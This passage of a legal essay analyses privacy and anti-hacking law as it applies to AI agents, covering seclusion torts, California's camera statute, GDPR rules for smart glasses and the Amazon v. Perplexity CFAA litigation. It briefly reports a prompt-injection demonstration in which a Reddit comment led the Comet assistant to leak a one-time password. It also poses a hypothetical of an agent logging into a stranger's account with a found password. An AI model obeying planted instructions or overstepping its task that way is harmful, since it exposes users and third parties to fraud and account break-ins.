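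Fuld's casual-observer standard could make private law stricter than police law for an AI agent. In *Ciraolo*, the officers' training made no difference. A casual observer, however, has no such training and wouldn't count the notes in a stranger's hand from across a banking hall, as an agent with a good camera could. But Fuld also required that the information not be available through "normal inquiry or observation", and a defendant could argue that drawing conclusions from parcels on a doorstep is normal.

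Judge Charles Breitel agreed with the result but thought Fuld should not have sorted the allegations one by one, since acts that are harmless separately may be wrongful in combination. He added that "exhaustive monitoring and cataloguing of acts normally disconnected and anonymous" could arguably invade privacy, even if every act took place in public. This was the mosaic theory 40 years before *Maynard*, in a case against a private company. An AI agent could do much the same monitoring and cataloguing with a month of video from a windowsill.

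Breitel's remark wasn't the court's holding, and anyone relying on it today would still have to show that the intrusion was highly offensive. This would be easier to show if a user had told the agent to follow one neighbour than if the agent had logged everybody who walked past. Nader also knew that people were following him, whereas someone whose movements an agent has reconstructed from ordinary footage may never find out.

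### Trespass by camera in California

California's legislature addressed devices directly in section 1708.8 of the Civil Code, which it passed in 1998 after Princess Diana died in a car chase involving photographers. The section covers what the legislature called a "constructive" invasion of privacy, in which the photographer does not enter the property. In the version on FindLaw, someone is liable for attempting, in an offensive manner, to capture an image, sound recording or "other physical impression" of a person's private or family activity with any device, if the result "could not have been achieved without a trespass" had the device not been used.

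*Kyllo*, decided three years later, uses nearly the same comparison but refers to physical intrusion instead of trespass. Both rules treat using a device in place of a break-in much like the break-in itself.

The California section differs from *Kyllo* in other ways that matter for AI agents. *Kyllo* applies to any detail of a home's interior, whereas the California section requires an impression of someone's private, personal or family activity, so the warmth of an empty garage would probably not count. But the section is not limited to homes, and it has no exception for devices in general public use, so a California homeowner keeps this protection even when a device becomes popular. The section originally covered only a "visual or auditory enhancing device", but since 1 January 2015 it has covered "any device" (Daily Journal, 2015).

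The new wording is slightly awkward. Every photograph requires a device, so a very literal reading might cover every picture of private life. A court would more likely ask whether someone could have had the same view from a lawful place. If a resident on the pavement can see the neighbours eating dinner, an ordinary photograph of them probably isn't a constructive invasion. It probably would be one to use a powerful lens to read over someone's shoulder at a desk inside the house.

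Private people don't always have more freedom to observe than the police. In 2015 the California Legislature's *CA AB856* expanded the section's provision on physical trespass to cover knowingly entering the airspace above someone's land without permission to capture private activity. A private person who flies a drone low over a garden to film a family may be liable, even though the U.S. Supreme Court let police look into a backyard from a plane and into a greenhouse from a helicopter.

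An AI agent's user could not easily avoid liability under the section by blaming the software. The section applies to a person who attempts to capture the image, even if the attempt fails, and someone who sends software to capture it is using a device. But the section does not cover drawing conclusions from what can be openly seen. An agent that recovers speech from a vibrating windowpane probably produces a sound recording within the meaning of the section, whereas one that infers from parcels and lights that the neighbours are away has captured only what anyone in the street could see.

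### The camera over the footpath

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private people as well as companies and most public bodies. It covers almost any computer processing of information about identifiable people, including video. The main exception for individuals is the household exemption, which covers what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Looking out of a window isn't data processing, so the exemption matters only when a camera or computer is involved.

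František Ryneš put up a camera after unknown people had repeatedly attacked his home and broken its windows. It recorded the entrance to his house, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. After another attack, he gave the recording to the police, and it helped them identify two suspects. One of them challenged the recording, and the Czech privacy regulator fined Ryneš. He argued that protecting his family was a household activity.

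The EU's highest court, the CJEU, disagreed in *Case C-212/13 Ryneš* (2014). Its central point, quoted by Courthouse News, was that a camera covering "even partially, a public space" is directed outwards from its owner's private setting. The judgment interpreted an older directive, but the GDPR uses the same words for the exemption.

Ryneš had not necessarily done anything wrong by filming. The CJEU's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), points out that the law still takes into account a person's legitimate interest in protecting property, health and life. Someone in his position has to justify the camera and comply with the other rules, such as telling people about it. Repeated attacks are a good justification, unlike curiosity about when the neighbours go out.

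In the United States, a resident's camera carries the least legal risk when it points at the public pavement and becomes risky when it can see into a house, whereas in the EU, pointing it at the pavement brings the resident under the GDPR. PONT Data&Privacy's *Camera surveillance at home* (2025) sets out the Dutch rule that a home camera may film only the owner's property and, in principle, not the public road. An AI agent that recorded the street from a Dutch windowsill would therefore start from a much weaker legal position than a resident watching from beside it.

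### Glasses with a camera and an assistant

With camera glasses, the resident can record while walking around, as well as from a windowsill. According to Digital Journal's *EU watchdog says smart glasses must give 'clear warnings' when recording* (2026), wearers can take photos, film, make calls, translate text and talk to an AI assistant. The assistant can answer questions about whatever is in the camera's view.

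Meta, which sells the glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, has also worked on recognizing faces. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that the glasses' companion app, which was on about 50 million phones, contained unreleased code called NameTag. According to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), the camera would have captured a face, software on the phone would have turned its features into a string of numbers, and the app would have compared these with profiles stored on the phone. A Meta spokesman called the feature "purely exploratory". The company removed the code a day after WIRED's report, according to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026).

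In July Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was still exploring several uses for identifying faces, including helping people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). In September Meta added glasses without a camera to its range (Holloway, 2026, *Meta unveils camera-free smart glasses as privacy pressure builds*). American senators have since asked the company to explain how it is reducing the privacy risks (Dent, 2026, *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*).

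The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, has gone into more detail. Under its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), wearers keep the household exemption if they share a video only with a friend or relative, or use the glasses for personal translation in a private setting. They lose it if they post the video publicly or wear the glasses for work or politics. The EDPB cites *Ryneš* for the principle that regulators must read the exemption narrowly, but it doesn't treat every recording in a public place as outside the exemption. An occasional clip is easier to call personal than footage from a fixed camera that runs all day. An assistant that continuously recorded its wearer's surroundings and kept a searchable archive would be much closer to Ryneš's fixed camera and hard disk.

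The Dutch regulator takes a stricter tone. It accepts that personal use is sometimes exempt, but says the privacy rules apply as soon as anyone shares the images, according to Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026). In November it tested six models of AI camera glasses and advised consumers not to buy any, as Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) reports.

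The EDPB says that even if the wearer is exempt, the GDPR still applies to the company that makes the glasses or runs the assistant. The exemption is personal to the wearer, so the provider doesn't inherit it. A provider that analyses a picture of passers-by to answer the wearer's question can be responsible for that processing in its own right, and should not rely on the wearer to inform the passers-by.

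Informing passers-by is difficult in practice. Meta's glasses have a small white light that blinks during recording, but 61 per cent of adults in a study by the German organisation HateAid did not recognize it as a recording signal (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). Some owners have physically disabled the light (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*).

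Regulators and governments disagree about whether providers may train AI on the footage. The EDPB thinks companies would find it "particularly difficult" to show a legitimate interest in doing so, according to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026). But Soares reports that EU governments support GDPR changes that would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and bar the company from training on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December 2026.

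### Which rules would a wearer break?

The answer depends much more on what the wearer does than on the glasses. The table covers only images. Its last column shows whether the GDPR would apply to the wearer, not whether the wearer would break it.

| What the wearer does | Intrusion upon seclusion | California section 1708.8 | Household exemption in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a street sign translated while people walk past | No | No | Probably applies |
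| Keeps a searchable video of every walk | Probably not, unless it targets someone | No | Probably lost |
| Reads the amount on a stranger's screen in a bank | Possibly, as in *Nader* | Probably not | Unclear |
| Uses software to read a letter through a window | Probably | Probably, if it shows someone's private activity | Unclear |
| Posts a video of strangers publicly | Not by posting alone | Not by posting alone | Lost |

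Recording sound is riskier. The EDPB warns that microphones on some glasses can pick up conversations the wearer isn't taking part in. In a state that requires only one participant's consent, a wearer who records a private conversation at the next table doesn't have any participant's consent.

Many buyers may not realize this. According to Soares, the Federation of German Consumer Organizations sued Ray-Ban in November for failing to tell buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. People can easily assume that if they are free to look around a street, they are also free to use the glasses there.

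Identifying a stranger by their face is harder to classify. People show their faces to everyone, and software that recognizes a face in a clear picture reveals no hidden signal, so neither *Kyllo* nor Fuld's opinion in *Nader* offers much support for a limit. Breitel's opinion does, because he was concerned with acts that are normally anonymous, and face recognition removes the anonymity. Illinois's biometric privacy statute goes further. It generally requires a private party to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and people have used it against the face-search company Clearview AI.

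Bosworth's example of people with impaired vision is the best argument for letting the glasses inherit a person's permission. A sighted friend is allowed to whisper the names of people coming into a room, and it seems harsh to deny a blind person the same help from software. But the friend can name only people the friend already knows. Glasses would do roughly the same job if they recognized the wearer's own acquaintances, with their agreement. If they could name anyone on the street, they would give the wearer an ability that neither the wearer nor the friend had before.

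## Whose access is it when an agent uses a person's account?

To buy boots for a customer, an AI agent has to enter a password-protected account on the shop's computers. The shop may want to serve the customer but keep the customer's software out. American courts have dealt with this conflict mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law Congress passed in 1986.

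### Access and authorization

The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has, and companies can also sue under it. A company that sues must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, lacked authorization or went beyond it, obtained information that way and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Nearly every computer on the internet counts as protected, so the hard questions are usually who entered the system (access) and whether that person was allowed in (authorization).

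California has a similar statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it.

The Ninth Circuit considered borrowed accounts in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that let people view their social networks in one place. In December 2008 it promoted a contest through the Facebook accounts of users who agreed. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop and blocked its internet address, so Power switched to other addresses. The court accepted that Power could at first have believed the users' consent was enough, but held that it lacked authorization once it had received the letter. The judges compared Power to a man who wants to borrow a friend's jewellery from a safe deposit box. Even if the friend gives him the key, he also needs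 the bank's permission to enter, and the bank can throw him out if he arrives with a shotgun.

In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), the same court sided with an outside company on computer-crime claims. Rimini sold technical support to businesses that used Oracle's software. It downloaded files on their behalf from Oracle's support website, using automated tools that the website's terms prohibited. A jury awarded Oracle about $14.4 million under the computer-crime laws of California and Nevada, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that part of the verdict. The court held that Rimini was entitled to take the files and did not break those laws merely by using a method Oracle had prohibited.

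Facebook had told Power to stay out altogether, whereas Oracle objected to the tools a permitted visitor used. A shop's ban on AI agents could be described either way. The ban shuts out the agent provider's product completely, as Facebook did with Power. But the customer can still buy anything by hand, so to the customer the ban looks like Oracle's rule about tools.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Justice Barrett compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. If it is up, a person who enters for a bad reason doesn't violate the statute. She worried that the government's reading would criminalize reading the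 news on a work computer against the employer's policy. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

### How the Comet assistant shops

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, much like Google Chrome, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, breaks down how the Assistant works in an account drawn from the Ninth Circuit's opinion. A user who wants boots from Amazon opens the site in Comet, signs in and types a request. After that:

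1. The browser asks Amazon's servers for a page, and Amazon sends it to the user's computer.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction, such as pressing a particular button.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

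The cycle repeats until the task is finished. Perplexity's computers choose the steps, but every request that reaches Amazon comes from the user's machine. Perplexity also said that Comet stores passwords only on the user's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

### Amazon's objections

Amazon's main complaint was that Perplexity concealed the Assistant's activity. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called the user-agent string. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed when the Assistant was active. Amazon said it would have used such a string to block the Assistant.

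Perplexity knew that Amazon objected, because Amazon had said so before Comet's release. In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. The complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. If so, Perplexity acted much as Power did when it changed IP addresses.

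Amazon also argued that the Assistant put customers' data at risk. The concern was reasonable, because an agent that reads web pages may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in one. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that a Reddit comment could make Comet fetch a one-time password from the user's email and post it publicly. An account with a saved card and home address is an obvious target for such an attack, and the shop will have to deal with some of the resulting fraud.

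Amazon had a commercial interest too. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to keep showing people ads and sponsored results, which an agent can skip. It also accused Amazon of denying that customers have a right to get an assistant or employee to act for them, as Customer Experience Dive reported.

The comparison with an employee doesn't fully support this strong form of the inheritance claim. Customers are free to shop through a human assistant, and shops mostly don't mind if the assistant logs in to the employer's account. But a shop that did mind could generally refuse to serve the assistant. Amazon's argument about concealment is harder to answer, since an assistant who had been turned away would not normally be entitled to come back in disguise. Perplexity's difficulty was that Amazon could easily have blocked an agent that identified itself.

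### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the lawsuit continues. As Cooley explains, she found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not Amazon's customers had. *Power Ventures* used the same reasoning. According to Wilson Sonsini, she considered it a close question.

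The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The pause let Comet's users keep shopping during the appeal.

Several groups filed briefs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, filed one jointly with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations. They argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers. EFF often advises programmers who worry that merely making a tool for visiting websites could expose them to a CFAA claim.

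The ACLU and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute were more concerned about research. Journalists and academics study online platforms with scrapers and browser extensions, and volunteers often give these tools access to their own accounts. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* summarizes the groups' warning that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage such work. A platform that disliked an investigation could tell the investigators to stop, and anyone who continued might be committing a crime.

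EFF's argument covers only some of these researchers. It fits well when a browser extension runs on a volunteer's laptop. A university that logs in to volunteers' accounts from its own servers would need a different argument, because those servers communicate with the platform.

Amazon had support as well, including a brief from News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade association of publishers.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked, according to Stockopedia, whether an AI agent ever has intent, and said that Congress had not written the 1986 statute with AI in mind.

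### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The court ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith's opinion followed *Van Buren* in defining access to a computer as entering the system or a particular part of it. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers in the most literal sense.

The court then considered whether Perplexity had entered by using the Assistant as its tool. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The Assistant could not be the one that accessed Amazon either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced.

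*Power Ventures* was the obvious obstacle, but the panel pointed out that most of that opinion was about authorization. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Power's own systems had also caused messages to appear on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The other comparison was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a browser extension had passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users, and a district court held that this was not access. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data, so neither case matched.

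The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied in this civil suit because the same statutory words also define the crime. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was unlawful, its users might be criminally liable for helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to punish people for shopping with an AI browser.

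Amazon's claim under California's statute failed for the same reason. The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, because customers who chose to use the Assistant would probably blame it for a bad purchase, and Amazon had offered little evidence of actual security harm. They thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Its opinion covers only access under the two statutes, for Perplexity's Assistant on Amazon's website, and leaves contract and tort claims open. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The court also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a website.

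Amazon asked for a rehearing two weeks later. It argued that the panel had failed to defer to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. Amazon also warned that the ruling weakens website owners' control over access by "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

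### Whose tool is it?

The holding that the Assistant is a tool, not a legal person, does not settle whose access it is. Tools can be used lawfully or unlawfully, and a hacker who runs a password-guessing program still accesses the computer. A court still has to decide whether the user or Perplexity is using the Assistant.

The panel based this on the fact that the user had asked for the task and that the requests to Amazon came from the user's computer. Where the requests came from can't be enough alone. Suppose a criminal infects thousands of home computers and remotely directs them to log in to their owners' bank accounts. All the requests to the bank come from the victims' computers, but nobody would conclude that the victims had accessed the bank and the criminal hadn't. The user's request must therefore matter a great deal.

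In the bank analogy from *Power Ventures*, Comet's user has not really given anyone else the key. The user enters the vault wearing an earpiece, and an adviser outside explains which box to open. The bank may dislike the adviser, but the adviser hasn't entered. The analogy is imperfect because an agent's user may be doing something else while the Assistant presses the buttons. It is still closer to the facts than Tung's suggestion about the key, if the password really stays on the user's computer.

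The ruling is less convincing on California's statute, the CDAFA. That law also covers people who cause access, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer's logic or memory. Perplexity's servers choose the buttons that the Assistant presses, and each press can send input to Amazon. The panel recognized that the definition was broader but held that the question was still who accesses the computer or causes the access. It could have concluded that both the user and Perplexity caused it. Because the CDAFA is also a criminal statute, the rule of lenity gave the judges a reason not to.

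Even so, Perplexity had a reasonable argument about intent. It argued in its reply brief that a company does not intentionally access a shop just by building a browser or responding automatically to users' prompts, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). Nobody at Perplexity decides what a particular user buys. But the company knew that its product would enter Amazon thousands of times after Amazon had objected, so its access is hard to call accidental.

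### When the browser runs on the provider's servers

Many agents don't run on the user's computer. OpenAI's Operator used a browser on OpenAI's own machines while the user watched remotely. With a cloud agent like this, the provider's computers send the requests to the shop.

Cooley and Wilson Sonsini both warn that such agents carry more risk. The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because Power's systems had dealt with Facebook directly, so that decision probably still applies to a provider whose servers deal directly with a shop. If the shop told the provider to stay out, the customer's consent might no longer be enough to authorize access.

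It is odd that so much depends on where the browser runs. In both designs, a model on the provider's servers examines the page and chooses the next step. The user types the same request and gets the same boots, and many users could not say which kind of agent they have.

The distinction between local and cloud agents does have some merit. A cloud provider may hold the passwords or active logins of millions of people, so one break-in could expose them all. With local agents, a thief would usually have to attack each user separately. A rule about which computers communicate is also easier for engineers to follow than a rule about how much control is too much. These are reasons to regulate how providers store passwords, but they don't show that the cloud provider's customer is no longer the person shopping.

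The copyright case *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*, supports treating the two designs alike. Cablevision, a cable television company, let subscribers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. The federal appeals court in New York held that the subscriber made each copy by pressing the record button, even though Cablevision owned and housed the servers. By analogy, a customer who sends a cloud agent to a shop is the one who accesses the shop.

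But the court in *Cablevision* contrasted a machine that automatically obeys a command with a human employee who operates the equipment on request. An AI agent falls between them. A machine told to "record channel 4 at nine" has nothing to decide, but an agent told to "find me some good walking boots" has to choose the search terms, the pages and perhaps the boots. The more an agent decides, the more it resembles the employee, whose employer might well be responsible. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court was also less willing to look only at who pressed the button, and held that a company that streamed television to subscribers was itself performing the programmes.

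*Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007) is more worrying for providers of both kinds. RMG supplied software that let ticket brokers buy tickets faster than people could. A federal judge in California granted an injunction against RMG itself, on grounds that included copyright and breach of the website's terms. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman understands RMG to have given the brokers the software and then kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He asks whether, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers.

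To reconcile the cases, Goldman also suggests that a provider might become responsible once it does enough to help its users, but nobody knows how much is enough. He thinks this would lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits. The simpler explanation is that the cases concern different legal wrongs. Both RMG and Perplexity could breach a contract or infringe a copyright without being the person who entered the computer.

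Amazon alleges that from November 2024 an earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro", placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. If so, the product would fail under almost any approach to inherited access, because Perplexity was using its own accounts and customers had no access for an agent to inherit.

### What the user risks

If an agent's access to Amazon counts as the user's, the user may also be the one who breaks Amazon's rules. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those customers, including under the CFAA.

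A CFAA claim against an ordinary customer looks weak. The customer has an account and a working password, so in *Van Buren*'s terms the gate is up. Under *Power Ventures*, breaking a website's terms is not enough on its own for liability. The claim would be stronger if Amazon closed the account and the customer got back in under a false name, or let an agent do so. Some uncertainty remains because the Supreme Court left open whether contractual limits on access count, but the Ninth Circuit's concern for users suggests that it would not be eager to treat them as criminals.

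Breach of contract is a more realistic risk. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers got a message saying continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon compared assistants like Muse to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

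Amazon is unlikely to sue somebody over a pair of boots, because it could prove little or no loss and would be suing a customer. But it can close the account, which would hurt someone who relies on it for repeat orders or has years of e-books there. The threat may work even if Amazon rarely carries it out. Goldman sees a wider danger if websites add more such terms, since people could get into legal trouble by using ordinary services without reading the rules. He also sees the case for respecting Amazon's wishes, because it stated them so clearly.

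Amazon would rather hold the provider responsible, and on 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in the district court. Constantin reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon might also revive its CFAA claim if it can show that Perplexity's servers communicated with its own, because the appeal was decided on the record as it stood in the summer.

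Amazon could argue that Perplexity accepted its terms by using the website, or that Perplexity wrongly encouraged customers to break their agreements with Amazon. With either argument, Amazon would not need to prove who accessed its computers.

### Buying the boots

Suppose a user in California asks an agent to buy walking boots through the user's account at an online shop. The shop's terms forbid AI agents, and the shop has objected in writing to the agent's provider.

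| | Local agent, in a browser on the user's laptop | Cloud agent, in a browser on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose computer contacts the shop? | The user's | The provider's |
| Who accesses the shop under the CFAA? | The user | Unsettled, but perhaps the provider |
| Does the shop's letter create a CFAA risk for the provider? | Probably not | Yes, under *Power Ventures* |
| Does the user breach the shop's terms? | Yes, if they are enforceable | Yes, if they are enforceable |
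| Can the shop block the agent? | Often with difficulty, if it looks like an ordinary browser | More easily, if it recognizes the provider's addresses |

The user's permission is the same in both columns, but the provider's position differs unless courts adopt the proposed presumption that an agent inherits its user's authorization. The ruling for Perplexity therefore gives only limited support to inheritance. It lets customers use their own access through a local tool but doesn't require the shop to tolerate the tool.

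Whether the agent logs in also matters. The Ninth Circuit has been more protective of people who collect pages that anyone can read without logging in, as in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). A user who only wanted to compare prices could have the agent stay signed out, though the shop's terms might still apply.

The hardest case is an agent that does more than its user asked. Suppose the boots are sold out in the user's size, and the agent logs in to the account of another customer who has a pair on order, using a password it found online. Neither the user nor the provider asked for this, and the user would be horrified by it. The CFAA requires intentional access by a person, and on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the agent isn't a person, so possibly nobody has violated the statute even though an account has been broken into. Hinderaker's question about intent didn't need an answer in Perplexity's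 case, because the Assistant was doing what users had asked, but it will need one in a case like this.

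## May an agent collect in bulk what anyone may read?

Anyone may read a neighbour's deeds, building permits and most court files. An AI agent can read all of these in a few minutes and combine them with whatever else the neighbour has left online. In cases about bulk collection from websites, American judges have mostly treated automation as a faster way to do something lawful. But in a case about criminal records, the US Supreme Court found a privacy interest in a compilation even though almost every item in it was public somewhere.

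### Scraping and the tape recorder

Scraping means using software to copy information from web pages, usually in bulk. The plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, were four professors and a news publisher who wanted to find out whether housing and hiring websites discriminate. Two of the professors were writing bots that would each search property websites while imitating a user of a particular race, and record the homes they were shown. Many websites prohibited bots or scraping in their terms. The plaintiffs feared prosecution under the CFAA and argued that this threat violated their freedom of speech.

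Judge John Bates let that claim go ahead. He called scraping "merely a technological advance that makes information collection easier" and compared it to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. He did not extend this reasoning to pages behind real barriers. Visitors to the National Mall in Washington may read the menu on the outside of a food truck, he explained, but may not break into the truck at night to look for recipes.

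The comparison comes close to the strong form of the inheritance claim, but Bates was deciding only whether the research was "arguably" connected with a constitutional interest. The law also often treats tape recording differently from taking notes, as California does for confidential meetings.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge Bates ended the case by ruling that the researchers would not violate the CFAA merely by breaking public websites' terms of service. Goldman, in *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, warned that they could still face claims for trespass and breach of contract. A letter telling them to stop might also bring back the risk of CFAA liability.

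The Ninth Circuit dealt with such a letter in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ used bots to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read without logging in. It sold employers analyses of the data, including predictions of which employees were most likely to be recruited away. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop. The court upheld a preliminary injunction that kept the public profiles open to hiQ, because it seriously doubted that the CFAA applies to pages anyone can visit without permission, even after the site operator has told a particular visitor to stay away.

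LinkedIn also argued on behalf of its members. More than 50 million of them had at some point chosen "Do Not Broadcast", a setting that lets people update a profile without alerting their contacts. An employee quietly looking for a new job might use it to avoid the boss's attention, but Keeper might alert the boss anyway. The judges were not persuaded, because they thought many members might have chosen the setting just to avoid bothering their contacts, and they gave more weight to hiQ's survival as a business.

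hiQ still lost in the end. In late 2022 the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

These cases mainly concern whether a collector may enter a website against the wishes of the company that runs it. The people described on the pages were not parties, so a ruling that hiQ did not break into LinkedIn doesn't establish that an employee has no complaint about Keeper.

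### Public in pieces, private as a summary

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the interests of the person a record describes. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, had asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four brothers named Medico, which list arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. A Pennsylvania commission had linked the family's company to organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. According to the Reporters Committee, the FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but withheld the rap sheet of Charles, the only surviving brother.

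The journalists relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. They argued that Charles Medico had little privacy to lose, because the events on a rap sheet are generally already on record at a court or police station. All nine justices ruled against them. Justice Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The scattered records had what he called "practical obscurity". He also noted that the FBI kept rap sheets until the subject turned 80, so its computers would preserve facts that people would otherwise have forgotten long before then.

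The phrase "practical obscurity" first appeared in this opinion, according to the Society of American Archivists. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* explains that obscurity used to protect court files because they sat in back rooms, and a reader had to go to the courthouse and ask a clerk for them. It also points out that people usually have no choice about giving information to courts and agencies. A crime victim whose statement ends up in a public file has not chosen to publish it, unlike someone who posts a photograph.

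The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger developed the idea into a general theory, notably in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015). They argue that information is safer the harder it is to find or understand. This makes obscurity a matter of degree, whereas lawyers tend to classify information as either public or private. In earlier work with Fred Stutzman, Hartzog identified four things that affect obscurity online: whether a search will find the information, whether anything restricts access to it, whether it identifies the person, and whether a stranger has enough context to understand it. An AI agent can search thoroughly, work out who somebody is and supply the missing context, so only restrictions on access, such as passwords, remain mostly effective against it.

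*Reporters Committee* restricts private people less than its language suggests. The Court was interpreting a FOIA exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. It decided what the FBI could withhold, and it did not forbid CBS to send reporters to every courthouse in Pennsylvania and compile its own list. The result also depended on FOIA's purpose of showing citizens what their government is doing, because a private person's criminal record reveals little about that. Even so, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the decision a "strikingly broad victory". Justices Blackmun and Brennan thought the rule too broad, since it might exempt a congressional candidate's recent conviction for tax fraud from disclosure.

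The opinion's lasting contribution is the idea that people have a privacy interest in a compilation apart from their interest in each item. Judges later reasoned similarly under the mosaic theory. But practical obscurity existed only because searching was difficult. If an agent can search every courthouse's website overnight, the FBI's summary reveals little that the public couldn't get elsewhere. A court could conclude either that the privacy interest has disappeared or that the law should now provide the protection that the difficulty of searching once did. Stevens did not have to choose, because searching was still difficult in 1989.

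### A search engine for faces

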